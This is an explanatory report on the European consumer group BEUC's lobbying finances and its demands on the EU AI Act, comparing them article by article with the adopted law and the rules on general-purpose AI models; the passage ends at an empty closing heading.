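# BEUC's lobbying spending and positions on the EU AI Act

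## What BEUC is, and what its declared budget measures

BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, is the Brussels-based umbrella group for Europe's national consumer organisations. The initials come from its French name, Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs. From 2021, it lobbied on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. No public source shows how much BEUC spent on that work. The nearest figures are an estimate of its spending on all EU lobbying in 2019 and, for later years, its entire annual budget.

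Consumer organisations from Belgium, Luxembourg, France, the Netherlands, Italy and Germany founded BEUC on 6 March 1962, according to the LobbyFacts data card *Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs (BEUC)*. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, run the LobbyFacts website to track lobbying in Brussels. BEUC had 45 members in 2024. Three of them, Testachats of Belgium, Altroconsumo of Italy and OCU of Spain, left on 1 January 2026. BEUC and Euroconsumers (2025) attributed their departure to different strategies and structures. That left 42 members in 31 countries, according to BEUC's *Our members*.

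Full members pay BEUC 0.45% of their income, and affiliate members, who have no vote in its general assembly, pay 0.30%. BEUC states in its *Financial Information* that it takes no money from companies. According to BEUC's *How we are funded*, staff also screen would-be funders and automatically refuse any funder if it is a company, if it or its board has strong ties to a company, if it has a stake in BEUC's activities, or if the work would distract from BEUC's mission.

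The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council, which represents national governments, agreed its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament agreed its own in June 2023. The three institutions then negotiated the final text in trilogues, the closed meetings where most EU laws are settled, and reached a deal in December 2023. Parliament and Council adopted the Act in spring 2024, and it entered into force that August, with its duties starting in stages. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed and changed some of those duties and has been in force since July 2026.

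### How the Transparency Register counts money

Organisations that lobby the EU institutions declare their aims, staff and finances in the Transparency Register, a public database. Registration is formally voluntary, but serious lobbyists have little choice but to register, because members of the Commission meet only registered lobbyists and only those on the Register may speak at public hearings of Parliament committees. The *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* between Parliament, Council and Commission, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, sets the current rules. The Register's *Guidelines* explain how to apply them.

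A registrant chooses whose interests it represents, and this choice determines which financial figure it must give. A company, or an association whose members are companies, declares its lobbying costs, which are its own estimate of what it spent on influencing EU policy in the last closed financial year. It adds up its lobbyists' pay, their share of rent and office costs, campaigns and events, travel, consultants' fees, and part of its subscriptions to trade associations, then picks the bracket that contains the total. In one example from the Guidelines, an organisation has 25 employees and office costs of €100,000. Five of the employees lobby full time, so the organisation counts €4,000 for each of them, or €20,000 in total.

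An organisation that does not represent commercial interests gives its total budget instead, as an exact sum. The EU Transparency Register defines this as the entire budget, "not only funds set aside for interest representation activities". The organisation also lists its main types of funding, and it names any contributor whose money exceeds both €10,000 and 10% of the budget. Charities and other non-governmental organisations normally belong in this group. A trade association does not, even if it is a non-profit body in law, because its members are businesses. (Consultancies and law firms that lobby for clients follow a further rule and declare the revenue from each client.)

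All registrants count staff by the same rule, which makes staff time a fairer basis than money for comparing BEUC with a company. They include only the people who lobby, and the Register converts their time into full-time equivalents (FTEs). For example, three employees who lobby for 40, 20 and 10 hours a week total 70 hours, or 1.75 FTE at 40 hours per full-time job. Staff figures still depend as much on registrants' honesty as spending figures do. The Register's secretariat checks entries and can ask to see the calculation, but registrants supply the figures themselves.

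Before the reform took effect in the Register in September 2021, BEUC too declared lobbying costs. LobbyFacts objected that the new split risked confusion and asked that every registrant declare its annual spending on lobbying. Transparency International's EU office called side-by-side comparison of the two groups "factually misleading" in *Lobbyists*, its Integrity Watch EU database of registrants. For example, a medical charity that spends €50 million a year on clinics and keeps one lobbyist in Brussels would appear in the Register with a figure of €50 million, while a manufacturer with the same turnover and one lobbyist would appear with perhaps €200,000. The EU Transparency Register's *Documents* still includes separate forms for the two groups, dated July 2026.

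Adding the lobbying spending of companies to that of their trade associations gives too high a total, because some of the money is counted twice. A company counts its subscription to an association as a lobbying cost, and the association counts the lobbying that the subscription pays for. The rules allow this double counting to avoid understating what any one organisation spends.

### BEUC's figures

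BEUC declared lobbying costs of between €2,500,000 and €2,749,000 for 2019, with 33 people making up 24.75 full-time equivalents (FTE). This is the last lobbying-cost figure LobbyFacts shows for BEUC. The site warns that both the costs and the staff numbers are extraordinarily high and possibly over-declared. They may stand out mainly because other organisations usually declare less. BEUC's main job is to represent its members in Brussels, so most of its staff could well be lobbying. However, 24.75 is exactly three-quarters of 33, which looks more like a round percentage applied to the whole team than a count of hours.

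The reform came five months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Since the reform, non-commercial bodies have not had to estimate their lobbying costs, so the total-budget rule covers all the negotiations on the Act. For those years, BEUC's own accounts are more useful than a Register entry because they break down the same total. The figures below come from BEUC's 2021, 2022 and 2024 annual reports.

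| | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Membership fees | €1,993,440 | €1,629,770 | €1,881,316 |
| EU operating grant | €1,923,650 | €2,061,845 | €2,400,000 |
| EU-funded projects | €1,538,493 | €682,320 | €303,363 |
| Private resources (mainly foundations) | €1,124,217 | €1,432,497 | €2,037,284 |
| Other income | €110,095 | €160,215 | €190,039 |
| **Total income** | **€6,689,895** | **€5,966,647** | **€6,812,002** |
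| Staff costs | €4,249,120 | €4,637,660 | €4,959,339 |
| **Total expenditure** | **€6,239,716** | **€6,293,674** | **€6,837,425** |

BEUC's total income barely changed between 2021 and 2024, but its sources did. EU project funding fell by four-fifths while foundation funding rose by about 80%, and by 2024 foundations gave BEUC more than its members did. Staff costs made up 68% of spending in 2021 and 73% in 2024.

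The table omits 2023 and 2025 because the sources available for those years do not give BEUC's income. For 2023, the company-data site Signumi's *Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs* gives only a surplus of €279,622. That figure is probably right, since the site's results for 2022 and 2024 match BEUC's accounts to within a few euros. For 2025, RSM InterAudit's *Statutory Auditor's report* gives a surplus of €363,612 and a balance sheet total of €8,026,345. The loss of three members' fees will not appear until the 2026 accounts.

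BEUC's 2021 income is roughly two and a half times its 2019 lobbying range, mostly because the income figure covers more than lobbying. It also pays for complaints against companies such as Nintendo and TikTok, training for consumer advisers, and projects that help households buy solar panels together. The lobbying part covers food labels, medicines, bank loans and car emissions as well as AI.

### What two full-time lobbyists would cost

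The 2019 declaration allows a rough illustration of staff costs, though not an estimate of what BEUC spent. Dividing the declared range by 24.75 full-time equivalents (FTEs) gives about €101,000 to €111,000 per FTE. BEUC's 2021 position paper on the AI Act names two contacts. If both had worked only on the Act, they would have cost roughly €0.2 million a year, or about 3% of BEUC's 2021 income. Over the three years from proposal to adoption, the total would be between €0.6 million and €0.7 million.

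The assumption of full-time work probably overstates the time staff spent on the Act. The EU was also negotiating the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act in 2021 and 2022, BEUC lobbied hard on both, and digital-policy staff in a small organisation rarely work on only one law. But the sum leaves out the director general, press officers and lawyers who spent part of their time on the Act. It also excludes events such as the debate "The AI Act: Machine rule or Consumer rules?", which BEUC held in 2021, and whatever national members spent on lobbying their own governments, which made up one of the two chambers that had to agree the text.

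BEUC's staff costs rose by 17% between 2021 and 2024, perhaps partly because it hired more people, so a rate from 2019 is likely to be too low for the later years of the negotiation. If BEUC overstated its costs and staff time in the same proportion, the cost per FTE does not change. If it overstated only the staff time, the true cost per FTE is higher than the calculated figure.

None of these corrections can be made precisely, but only a large error would bring the figure of €0.2 million a year close to BEUC's total budget. The €6.8 million figure for 2024 overstates BEUC's spending on AI lobbying by a factor of ten or more under any plausible assumption about staffing.

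### Foundation money for work on AI

Some of BEUC's foundation grants relate more directly to the AI Act than its general budget does. The Ford Foundation gave core support to BEUC's digital rights programme from 2020 to 2022, when BEUC formed its position on the Act. Core support funds a whole programme, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it was spent on AI.

Luminate, a foundation that the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar helped to set up, paid for work on collective redress, legal action in which a qualified body, such as a consumer organisation, seeks an injunction or compensation for many people at once. A first project ran from October 2021 to September 2023 and, as BEUC described it, helped consumer and digital rights groups contribute to national laws implementing the Representative Actions Directive, the EU's 2020 law on collective redress. In a second project, covering 2024 and 2025,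 BEUC gave online training on the AI Act as a basis for such actions. It would be a mistake to count this grant as money for lobbying on the Act, because the training was preparation for using the law in court and most of it came after the text was final.

BEUC's annual reports list these funders but not how much each one gave. The Register may not show the amounts either. On a budget of €6.8 million, its 10% disclosure threshold is about €681,000, and a foundation can pay for several posts with much less.

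BEUC has also worked on technical standards, the detailed specifications that companies can follow to show that an AI system meets the Act's requirements. From 2022 to 2024, BEUC and its sister organisation ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, ran a project to involve more civil society groups in this work. One aim was to keep standards bodies from deciding questions about fundamental rights that belong to lawmakers. ANEC then received €105,120 for AI standardisation up to December 2025, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Announcing €2m further grantmaking to support work on AI & Society* (2024). Among other things, the grant pays for an expert on the European committee that drafts the AI standards. It strengthens the consumer side in a field where large technology companies are well represented, but it does not count as BEUC's spending because ANEC is the grantee.

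### The EU as BEUC's largest funder

Public money is the biggest single item in BEUC's income. In 2024 the EU's operating grant made up 35.2% of the total, and EU-funded projects brought the share to almost 40%. The grant equalled nearly half of that year's staff costs. In its call for applications, EISMEA (2024), the EU agency that manages the money, listed BEUC as the only eligible applicant for €2.4 million.

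Critics of such grants object that the EU is paying groups to lobby it. They argue that when the Commission proposes a law, a group partly funded by the EU calls for it to go further, and officials can then cite that as public demand. They also object that taxpayers who want less regulation have to fund groups that argue for more. In 2025, members of the centre-right European People's Party repeatedly raised this objection in the European Parliament, mainly against environmental groups with grants from LIFE, the EU's environment programme. BEUC's grant comes from the consumer strand of the Single Market Programme, but the same objection applies in principle.

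The case for the grant is that without a subsidy, lawmakers would hear mostly from companies. A company with a great deal to lose from a rule on credit scoring will pay for its own lobbyists, but each of the millions of people whom banks score has too little at stake to do the same. The EU is open about this purpose: EISMEA listed making "the voice of consumer organisations heard in EU policy making" among BEUC's objectives, and Parliament and the Council passed the regulation that is the grant's legal basis. The Register's rules also require every registrant, including companies, to declare EU grants towards operating costs.

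BEUC's conduct on the AI Act somewhat supports this defence. In 2021 it criticised the Commission's proposal as too narrow, and a year later it said it was disappointed with the Council's position. It would probably have done neither if its funder dictated its positions. But in both cases BEUC wanted more regulation, and a sceptic can fairly answer that the worry was about public money going to groups that want the EU to do more, not about obedience. BEUC's record on one law cannot settle much on that point, because consumer organisations would probably want stronger consumer protection whoever funded them.

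Under its funding policy, BEUC can refuse a donor that has a vested interest in its activities or a direct connection with them. Taken literally, that would rule out the EU, whose institutions write the laws on which BEUC lobbies, but presumably BEUC means the test for private donors. The EU's operating grant supports BEUC as a whole, not its AI work in particular. If the grant were spread evenly over all of BEUC's work, the 2024 share would cover €70,000 to €80,000 a year of the cost of the two posts in the illustration above.

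## Consumer rights and redress: what BEUC asked for and what the law gave

On the day the Commission published its proposal, BEUC objected in a press release, *EU proposal for artificial intelligence law is weak on consumer protection* (2021), that the draft covered too few everyday uses of AI, ignored economic harm and gave consumers no rights or remedies. Six months later, BEUC set out its demands in full in a position paper, *Regulating AI to Protect the Consumer* (2021).

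The draft placed nearly all its duties on high-risk AI systems, those used for purposes the Act lists as dangerous enough to need checks, such as credit scoring. For most other AI, including smart meters, connected toys and the software that picks what people see on social media, it relied on voluntary codes of conduct. It also defined a "user" as a person or organisation using AI professionally, usually a business or an institution. A person who talked to a virtual assistant at home, or whose bank used AI to score their credit, was not a user and had no rights under the draft.

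BEUC thought this narrow scope was worse than having no rules for the remaining systems, because the Act would also stop national governments from regulating them. The draft defined AI broadly and barred member states from restricting it unless the Act allowed them to. BEUC asked for a clause letting governments go further in the public interest. The argument against such a clause is that a company should be able to sell one product across the EU without meeting 27 sets of rules, and a working internal market is the first purpose listed in the Act. The final text lets governments pass laws more favourable to workers but has no such clause for consumers, although existing EU consumer law still applies.

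### Principles, bans and checks

BEUC accepted that riskier systems should carry heavier duties, but it wanted basic principles such as fairness, transparency and non-discrimination to bind all AI systems. It argued that a consumer harmed by AI does not care which risk category the system was in. Lawmakers and industry wanted to keep the burden proportionate to the risk. DOT Europe, a trade association of internet companies, defended rules based on how a system is used in its statement *AI Act*, though in the dispute over general-purpose AI models. A binding duty of fairness on every spam filter would probably create a lot of paperwork for little benefit. But the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies principles of fairness and transparency to low-risk uses of personal data.

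The draft banned AI that manipulated people through subliminal techniques, but only if it caused physical or psychological harm. BEUC wanted the ban to cover economic harm too. One of its examples was insurers that raise prices for the customers least likely to switch. It also objected to having to prove that a company intended the harm, since EU law on unfair commercial practices has no such requirement.

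BEUC asked for a ban on social scoring by companies as well as public authorities. Social scoring means rating people's trustworthiness from their behaviour or personal traits, and BEUC pointed out that Airbnb had patented a system to do this from online data. BEUC also wanted emotion recognition limited to health and research, partly because researchers doubt that software can reliably read feelings from faces.

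BEUC also wanted insurance pricing on the high-risk list. Its Dutch member, Consumentenbond, had found that home insurance premiums rose by up to 30% for some groups as insurers relied more on data from outside firms, some of it false. This is good evidence that data-driven pricing can go wrong, but weaker evidence about AI, since bad data can lead an insurer to misprice a policy even with a simple formula.

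For most high-risk systems, the draft let companies check their own compliance. BEUC saw a conflict of interest, because those companies also want to sell their products quickly, and it asked for an outside assessor in every high-risk case. It cited a survey by the International Federation of Inspection Agencies in which independently checked products complied with safety rules much more often than self-declared ones. The federation's members sell such checks, so the survey deserves some caution. Lawmakers argued in the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, that existing certifiers had mostly worked on product safety and that AI posed different risks. They therefore limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase".

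BEUC wrote its chapter on technical standards with its sister organisation ANEC. If a company follows a harmonised standard, which a European standards body drafts at the Commission's request, authorities presume that its system meets the Act's requirements. BEUC and ANEC warned that this could leave political decisions to private committees where industry dominates. For example, the draft Act required companies to examine their data for bias but did not specify which biases it prohibited, so a standards committee might decide. The two groups asked for more detailed rules in the Act itself, with standards confined to technical matters, and for public money to help consumer groups take part in drafting. They did not dispute leaving measurement methods to engineers, which is reasonable because lawmakers probably could not have written every test into the Act and standards are easier to update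 than laws.

### What the redress package would do

In November 2022 BEUC published five invented cases in *The limits of the AI Act and why consumers need better protection*. In one, Imanol wants to rent a flat in Rome for a weekend. The rental platform's AI software scans his social media activity, predicts that he will want to party and gives him a low score, so he cannot book a flat that suits him and is within his budget.

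BEUC used this case to argue for a ban on private social scoring, but the case also shows how the rights in the 2021 paper would work together. With a right to an explanation, Imanol could find out that software had rated him and why. With a right to object, he could ask for a person to review the decision. If the platform had broken the Act, he could complain to a national authority or to the platform itself, which would have to reply within a short time. He could also sue for compensation for losses such as the extra cost of another flat.

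Few people would go to court over one weekend, because the legal costs could easily exceed the loss. BEUC therefore wanted consumer organisations to be able to represent people like Imanol, and to bring complaints in the general interest without any individual's mandate. It also asked lawmakers to add the AI Act to the annex of the Representative Actions Directive, which lists the laws whose breach can be grounds for a collective action. BEUC called such actions consumers' "only realistic possibility to seek justice". With the Act on that list, a single case could cover every guest the software had wrongly turned away.

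### The Council position and the high-risk "loophole"

The Council adopted its position a few weeks after BEUC published these cases. National governments had moved towards BEUC's position on some points by extending the ban on social scoring to companies and adding life and health insurance to the high-risk list, but BEUC was still disappointed. Agence Europe's *AI Act, BEUC wants European Parliament's approach to prevail in interinstitutional negotiations* reported that in July 2023 BEUC asked negotiators to follow Parliament's text on a large majority of points.

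BEUC opposed both Parliament and the Council on one point, the classification of high-risk systems. The Commission's draft automatically classified every system intended for a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring, as high-risk. Parliament and the Council each added a filter that would let a developer decide that its own system was not high-risk. On 7 September 2023, BEUC, European Digital Rights, Access Now and 115 other organisations called for the filter's removal in a joint statement, *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023). BEUC attributed the filter to corporate lobbying. On 2 October, it repeated the demand in a letter to policymakers, *AI Act* (2023), and asked them to return to the Commission's original text on this point.

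The argument for a filter is that Annex III describes such broad areas of use that, without one, a program that only sorts job applications into folders could face the same duties as a program that ranks the applicants. But the company with the most to gain from an exemption decides whether its program qualifies.

Negotiators kept the filter but narrowed it. Under Article 6, a provider can claim the exemption if the system poses no significant risk and, for instance, performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system, and authorities can fine a company that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people. Credit scoring and life insurance pricing nearly always involve profiling, so this rule closes much of the loophole for consumers.

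### The demands compared with the adopted Act

The table compares BEUC's demands with the adopted AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It uses the final text from the Council of the European Union and the provisions on the European Commission's AI Act website, including *Article 86* and *Article 110*. The Digital Omnibus on AI later postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

| BEUC's demand | What the adopted Act contains | Result |
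| --- | --- | --- |
| Binding principles for all AI systems | Seven non-binding principles in recital 27 | Refused |
| Ban on manipulation that causes economic harm | Article 5 bans manipulation that causes "significant harm"; recital 29 includes harm to financial interests | Partly met |
| Ban on exploiting financial or temporary vulnerability | Article 5 covers a person's "specific social or economic situation", but does not mention grief or distress | Partly met |
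| Ban on social scoring by companies | Article 5 covers companies, but only if the score leads to certain kinds of unfair treatment | Partly met |
| Ban on remote biometric identification by companies in public places | Article 5 restricts only real-time use for law enforcement; Annex III lists remote identification as high-risk | Refused |
| Ban on emotion recognition outside health and research | Article 5 bans it at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions; elsewhere it is high-risk | Partly met |
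| Insurance pricing on the high-risk list | Annex III lists life and health insurance only | Partly met |
| Automatic high-risk status for all Annex III uses | Article 6 allows exemptions, but not for profiling | Partly met |
| Outside assessment of all high-risk systems | Article 43 lets providers assess themselves in every Annex III area except biometrics, and sometimes there too | Refused |
| Standards confined to technical matters | Article 40 has no such limit | Refused |
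| Right to an explanation | Article 86, for most high-risk uses in Annex III | Partly met |
| Right to object and obtain human intervention | No such right | Refused |
| Right to complain to an authority | Article 85 | Met |
| Right to sue for compensation under the Act | No such right | Refused |
| Duty on companies to handle consumers' complaints | No such duty | Refused |
| Representation by consumer organisations | Organisations can complain in their own name under Article 85, but the Act has no general right of representation | Partly met |
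| Listing in the Representative Actions Directive | Article 110 | Met |

By this count, lawmakers met two of BEUC's demands in full and eight in part, and refused seven. The totals depend on how one divides the demands, which are not equally important. For example, the AI Act's listing in the Representative Actions Directive probably matters more to BEUC than the wording on temporary vulnerability, because BEUC's members can use the listing to bring cases.

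Several of BEUC's partial gains are substantial. The draft banned manipulation only when it used subliminal techniques and was intended to distort behaviour. The final ban drops the subliminal requirement and also covers AI that has the effect of distorting behaviour, even without intent. BEUC also wanted companies to bear the burden of proving that they had complied with all the bans, but the manipulation ban does not include this.

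Emotion recognition moved from a simple transparency duty in the draft to a ban in some settings and high-risk status in the rest. In another of BEUC's cases, software classifies Joana, from Poland, as sad during video calls, and she starts to receive advertisements for medicines. The adopted Act does not ban this use but classifies the system as high-risk. Consumers fared worse on car insurance. BEUC used the example of Barbara, who pays a higher premium because she lives in a poor neighbourhood, to argue that insurance belonged on the high-risk list, but the final list leaves out car insurance.

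Lawmakers gave BEUC and ANEC more of what they wanted on participation in standard-setting than on the substance of the standards. Article 40 calls for balanced representation of interests and the effective participation of all stakeholders. Article 41 lets the Commission write its own specifications if a standard does too little for fundamental rights, but only when no suitable standard has been officially published or is expected soon.

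Imanol would be better off under the adopted Act than under the Commission's draft, but would still lack several of the rights BEUC wanted. The ban on social scoring now applies to companies, and it covers scores that lead to unfavourable treatment in a setting unrelated to where the data came from. Deciding a flat rental on the basis of social media posts seems to fall under the ban. The platform could reply that it was checking guests for a specific purpose, which recital 31 permits if the check is otherwise lawful. The ban has been in force since 2 February 2025 and must be applied case by case, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator.

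If the ban did not apply, Imanol would have no right to an explanation under the Act, because holiday rentals are not in Annex III. Felix, whom BEUC imagined losing a credit card because of errors in his credit history, could use Article 86 to ask the bank what part the AI system played in its decision and what the decision's main elements were. The right covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) called the right a welcome addition to a proposal that had lacked individual rights. The Digital Omnibus left the wording of Article 86 unchanged.

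Both men could complain to an authority, and so could a consumer organisation. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, notes that organisations have this right, but also that the Act gives people fewer rights than laws such as the GDPR. Article 85 requires the authority to take complaints into account in its work, but it does not give the person who complains a right to a decision.

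### The compensation gap

The AI Act lets people complain about violations and is listed in the Representative Actions Directive, but neither gives consumers a right to compensation. Under the Directive, a court can order compensation only where another EU or national law provides for it, and the AI Act does not. If a company breaks the Act, a consumer organisation can therefore seek an injunction more easily than it can recover consumers' losses.

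Recital 170 of the AI Act states that EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people harmed by AI systems. A victim may indeed be able to sue under the GDPR, anti-discrimination law or negligence law, but BEUC objected that people often cannot prove such a claim.

BEUC had made that case in January 2022 in *Adapting Civil Liability Rules to the New Digital Technologies*. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985, victims had to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused their harm. BEUC cited a 2018 Commission report in which 53% of rejected claims failed for lack of this proof. That figure covers products in general, and some of the claims may have failed because the product was not at fault. But BEUC's reasoning also applies to AI, where the evidence is often in code and data that only the company holds.

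BEUC wanted to shift the burden of proof to the producer. It argued that making companies disclose technical documents would not be enough, because consumers lack the expertise to read them and companies could invoke trade secrets. Producers can fairly object that a full reversal would sometimes make them pay for harm their product did not cause, because nobody could establish what had happened. As a middle course, courts could presume a defect when the claimant has a plausible case and the technology makes proof too difficult.

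In September 2022 the Commission proposed a new Product Liability Directive and an AI Liability Directive. The AI Liability Directive covered claims based on fault, such as a company's failure to follow the AI Act. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the company's fault had led to the AI output that did the damage. It would also have joined the list of laws open to representative actions. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

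BEUC doubted from the start that a separate liability law for AI was the best approach, and hoped an ambitious reform of product liability would solve most of the problems. It got much of that reform in the new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers the loss of personal data files and medically recognised psychological harm, and drops the old €500 threshold for property damage, which BEUC had blamed for keeping small claims out of court. Claimants still have to prove their case, but courts can order the disclosure of evidence. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

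The new directive does not cover financial loss or discrimination on their own, which are the main harms in BEUC's cases. It could help the family of Lisa, a four-year-old whose AI home assistant dares her to put her finger in an electrical socket. It does not cover Imanol's more expensive weekend, Barbara's higher premium or Felix's refused credit card. To get compensation, these three consumers would have to rely on the GDPR or national law, and in many cases prove their claims without the help that the AI Liability Directive would have given them.

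## General-purpose AI: what BEUC asked for and what the law gave

BEUC's 2021 position paper has no chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. BEUC wrote it a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Commission's draft had no category for these models either. The draft tied most duties to an AI system's intended purpose, the use its provider meant it for. BEUC did doubt that a list of specific uses would suit applications not yet developed, and it wanted the ban on manipulation to cover foreseeable misuse.

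To see the gap in the 2021 draft, suppose an online shop licenses a chatbot model from another company and builds a shopping assistant on it. When a customer asks for the best coffee machine, the assistant recommends the shop's own brand. The Norwegian Consumer Council's *Ghost in the machine* (2023) used a similar query to warn that platforms could favour their own products this way. Under the draft, recommending coffee machines was not a high-risk use, so the shop would only have had to tell customers they were talking to software. The model's developer would probably have had no obligations, because it had no particular use in mind.

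If the shop then used the model to decide which customers could pay in instalments, it would be scoring their credit, which is a high-risk use. The shop would therefore have to document training data it had never seen and look for biases it might be unable to correct, while the law might not cover the company that chose the data.

### BEUC's campaign after ChatGPT

BEUC first turned to existing laws because the AI Act would not take effect for years. On 30 March 2023, it asked EU and national authorities to investigate ChatGPT and similar chatbots (*Investigation by EU authorities needed into ChatGPT technology*, 2023). The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American group, had filed a complaint about GPT-4 with the US Federal Trade Commission that day. In April BEUC wrote to the EU's networks of product safety and consumer protection authorities, as Reuters reported in *Consumer protection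 bodies urged to investigate ChatGPT, others* (2023).

The Norwegian Consumer Council, a BEUC member, published *Ghost in the Machine* on 20 June. BEUC contributed to it, so BEUC was not an outside endorser when it later used the report. The report covered false answers, privacy, fraud and discrimination, and proposed restricting chatbots that simulate emotions or write in the first person. It set aside the risk of human-level AI as hypothetical and warned that attention to such scenarios could leave present harms poorly regulated.

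On the day of publication, consumer groups from 14 countries asked their national authorities to investigate, according to BEUC's *Consumer groups call on regulators to investigate generative AI risks* (2023). The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, already had a ChatGPT taskforce. BEUC can claim little credit for the taskforce, since Italy's regulator had acted against ChatGPT before BEUC sent its letters.

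BEUC published its recommendations for the trilogues on 25 July 2023 in *AI and Generative AI* (2023). It wanted specific rules for all generative AI systems, including those outside high-risk uses. Agence Europe reported three further demands:

- Anyone deploying a generative system should monitor how it affects consumers throughout its life and deal with the effects.
- Companies should publish documentation of their risk assessments, with a short, less technical version telling consumers which risks remain.
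- If an assessment finds a risk, the system should go on the market only if the company can mitigate it.

The first two closely follow recommendations in *Ghost in the Machine*, which would have required both developers and deployers to publish their risk assessments. For duties aimed specifically at model developers, BEUC relied on Parliament's text, asking negotiators in its letter of 2 October to follow Article 28b.

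### Three texts on the negotiating table

Parliament regulated "foundation models", its term for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, while the Council regulated "general purpose AI systems". The table follows the Norwegian Consumer Council's comparison, with details of Parliament's text from Inside Privacy, a law blog.

| | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 |
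| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers the main duties | A high-risk intended purpose | A possible high-risk use | Offering a foundation model, whatever its use |
| Main duties | High-risk duties for the system's provider | High-risk duties for the general-purpose system's provider | Reducing risks, checking data for bias, performance and cybersecurity, energy efficiency, documentation, registration |
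| Extra duties for generative models | None | None | Transparency, safeguards against unlawful content, a summary of copyrighted training data |
| Way out | Any purpose not on the high-risk list | Excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions, in good faith | None, even for open-source models |

The Council's text could have been the strictest or the weakest, depending on how courts read "good faith". On a strict reading, nearly every chatbot model would have carried the full high-risk duties, because a developer can hardly guarantee that nobody will ever use one to screen job applicants. Developers could have avoided those duties on a loose reading by adding a sentence to the instructions.

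BEUC objected to both on the grounds that chatbots can harm people outside any high-risk use. In the October letter, it warned that rules limited to high-risk uses would barely cover ChatGPT or Replika, a companion chatbot. It also wanted the rules to apply to small companies, pointing out that few people had heard of OpenAI until recently.

### The dispute over foundation models

Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, sought a compromise with different duties for different classes of model. On 23 October, in *EU risks under-regulating generative AI* (2023), BEUC criticised leaked proposals as unclear and feared that only the systems of very large companies would face adequate rules. About fifteen start-up associations published an open letter the same day, as Mangin reported in *BEUC concerned about outcome of potential final round of inter-institutional negotiations*.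 They also complained that the rules were unclear, but thought the duties would be too heavy for their members.

France, Germany and Italy went further on 18 November in a joint paper, which Agence Europe described in *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. They argued that the risks come from how people apply AI, not from the technology itself. They wanted the Act to regulate general-purpose systems and their uses, and to leave foundation models to "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct. Developers would publish data sheets describing each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies, and would face sanctions only after repeated breaches.

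Mistral, a French start-up that develops such models, took a similar position. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that month that the Act should regulate product safety, not the underlying models. Nine days after the three governments' paper, DOT Europe and other technology associations objected to the proposed rules on models, partly because the scope and definitions were unclear.

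This case has some merit. The same model may draft birthday greetings in one product and give medical advice in another, and the company that builds the product usually knows more about who will use it and how. Fixed compliance costs are also a bigger burden for a start-up than for Google. The Norwegian Consumer Council acknowledged that once a developer releases an open-source model, it can no longer stop others from removing the safeguards.

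But the shop in the example cannot retrain a model it has only licensed. If the model is biased because of its training data, hundreds of shops may have the same problem, and the developer can best find and fix it. The argument about open-source models also supports testing before release, since the developer loses control afterwards. So it makes sense for a law to put some duties on each company. The better objection to Parliament's text was that it imposed much the same duties on a small developer as on OpenAI.

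The dispute nearly delayed the whole law. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that wanted strict rules, warned that the reported breakdown in talks was putting the law's other protections at risk. The rules for foundation models were still unsettled when the Council of the EU (2023) listed the issues for the fifth trilogue in December, the meeting that produced the deal.

### What Articles 51 to 56 require

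The adopted Act has duties for all general-purpose AI models and further duties for the most powerful ones. Under Article 53, every provider must:

- keep technical documentation on the model's training and testing, and give it to authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
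- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act uses that term for large-scale risks from the most capable models, including risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 55 requires providers of models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

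Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) times the units of text in its training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion units needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations and passes the threshold. With half as many parameters, it would fall below. Under Article 52, a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, considering factors such as how many people use it.

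Computing power is easy to measure, and companies can estimate it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to consumer harm. A small model running a companion chatbot for lonely teenagers could do more damage than a much larger one that writes software. The Commission can also designate models by their reach, but this helps only if it uses that power.

The law closed part of the gap for the shop's instalment plan. The developer must now tell the shop what the model can and cannot do, although the shop remains responsible for the credit-scoring system. The customer who asked about coffee machines gained much less. *Ghost in the Machine* had proposed making the shop reveal that its commercial interests shaped the recommendation. The Act does not require this, although the shop must disclose that the assistant is AI. The customer would have to rely on existing consumer law to learn about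 the shop's commercial interests.

### BEUC's verdict on the deal

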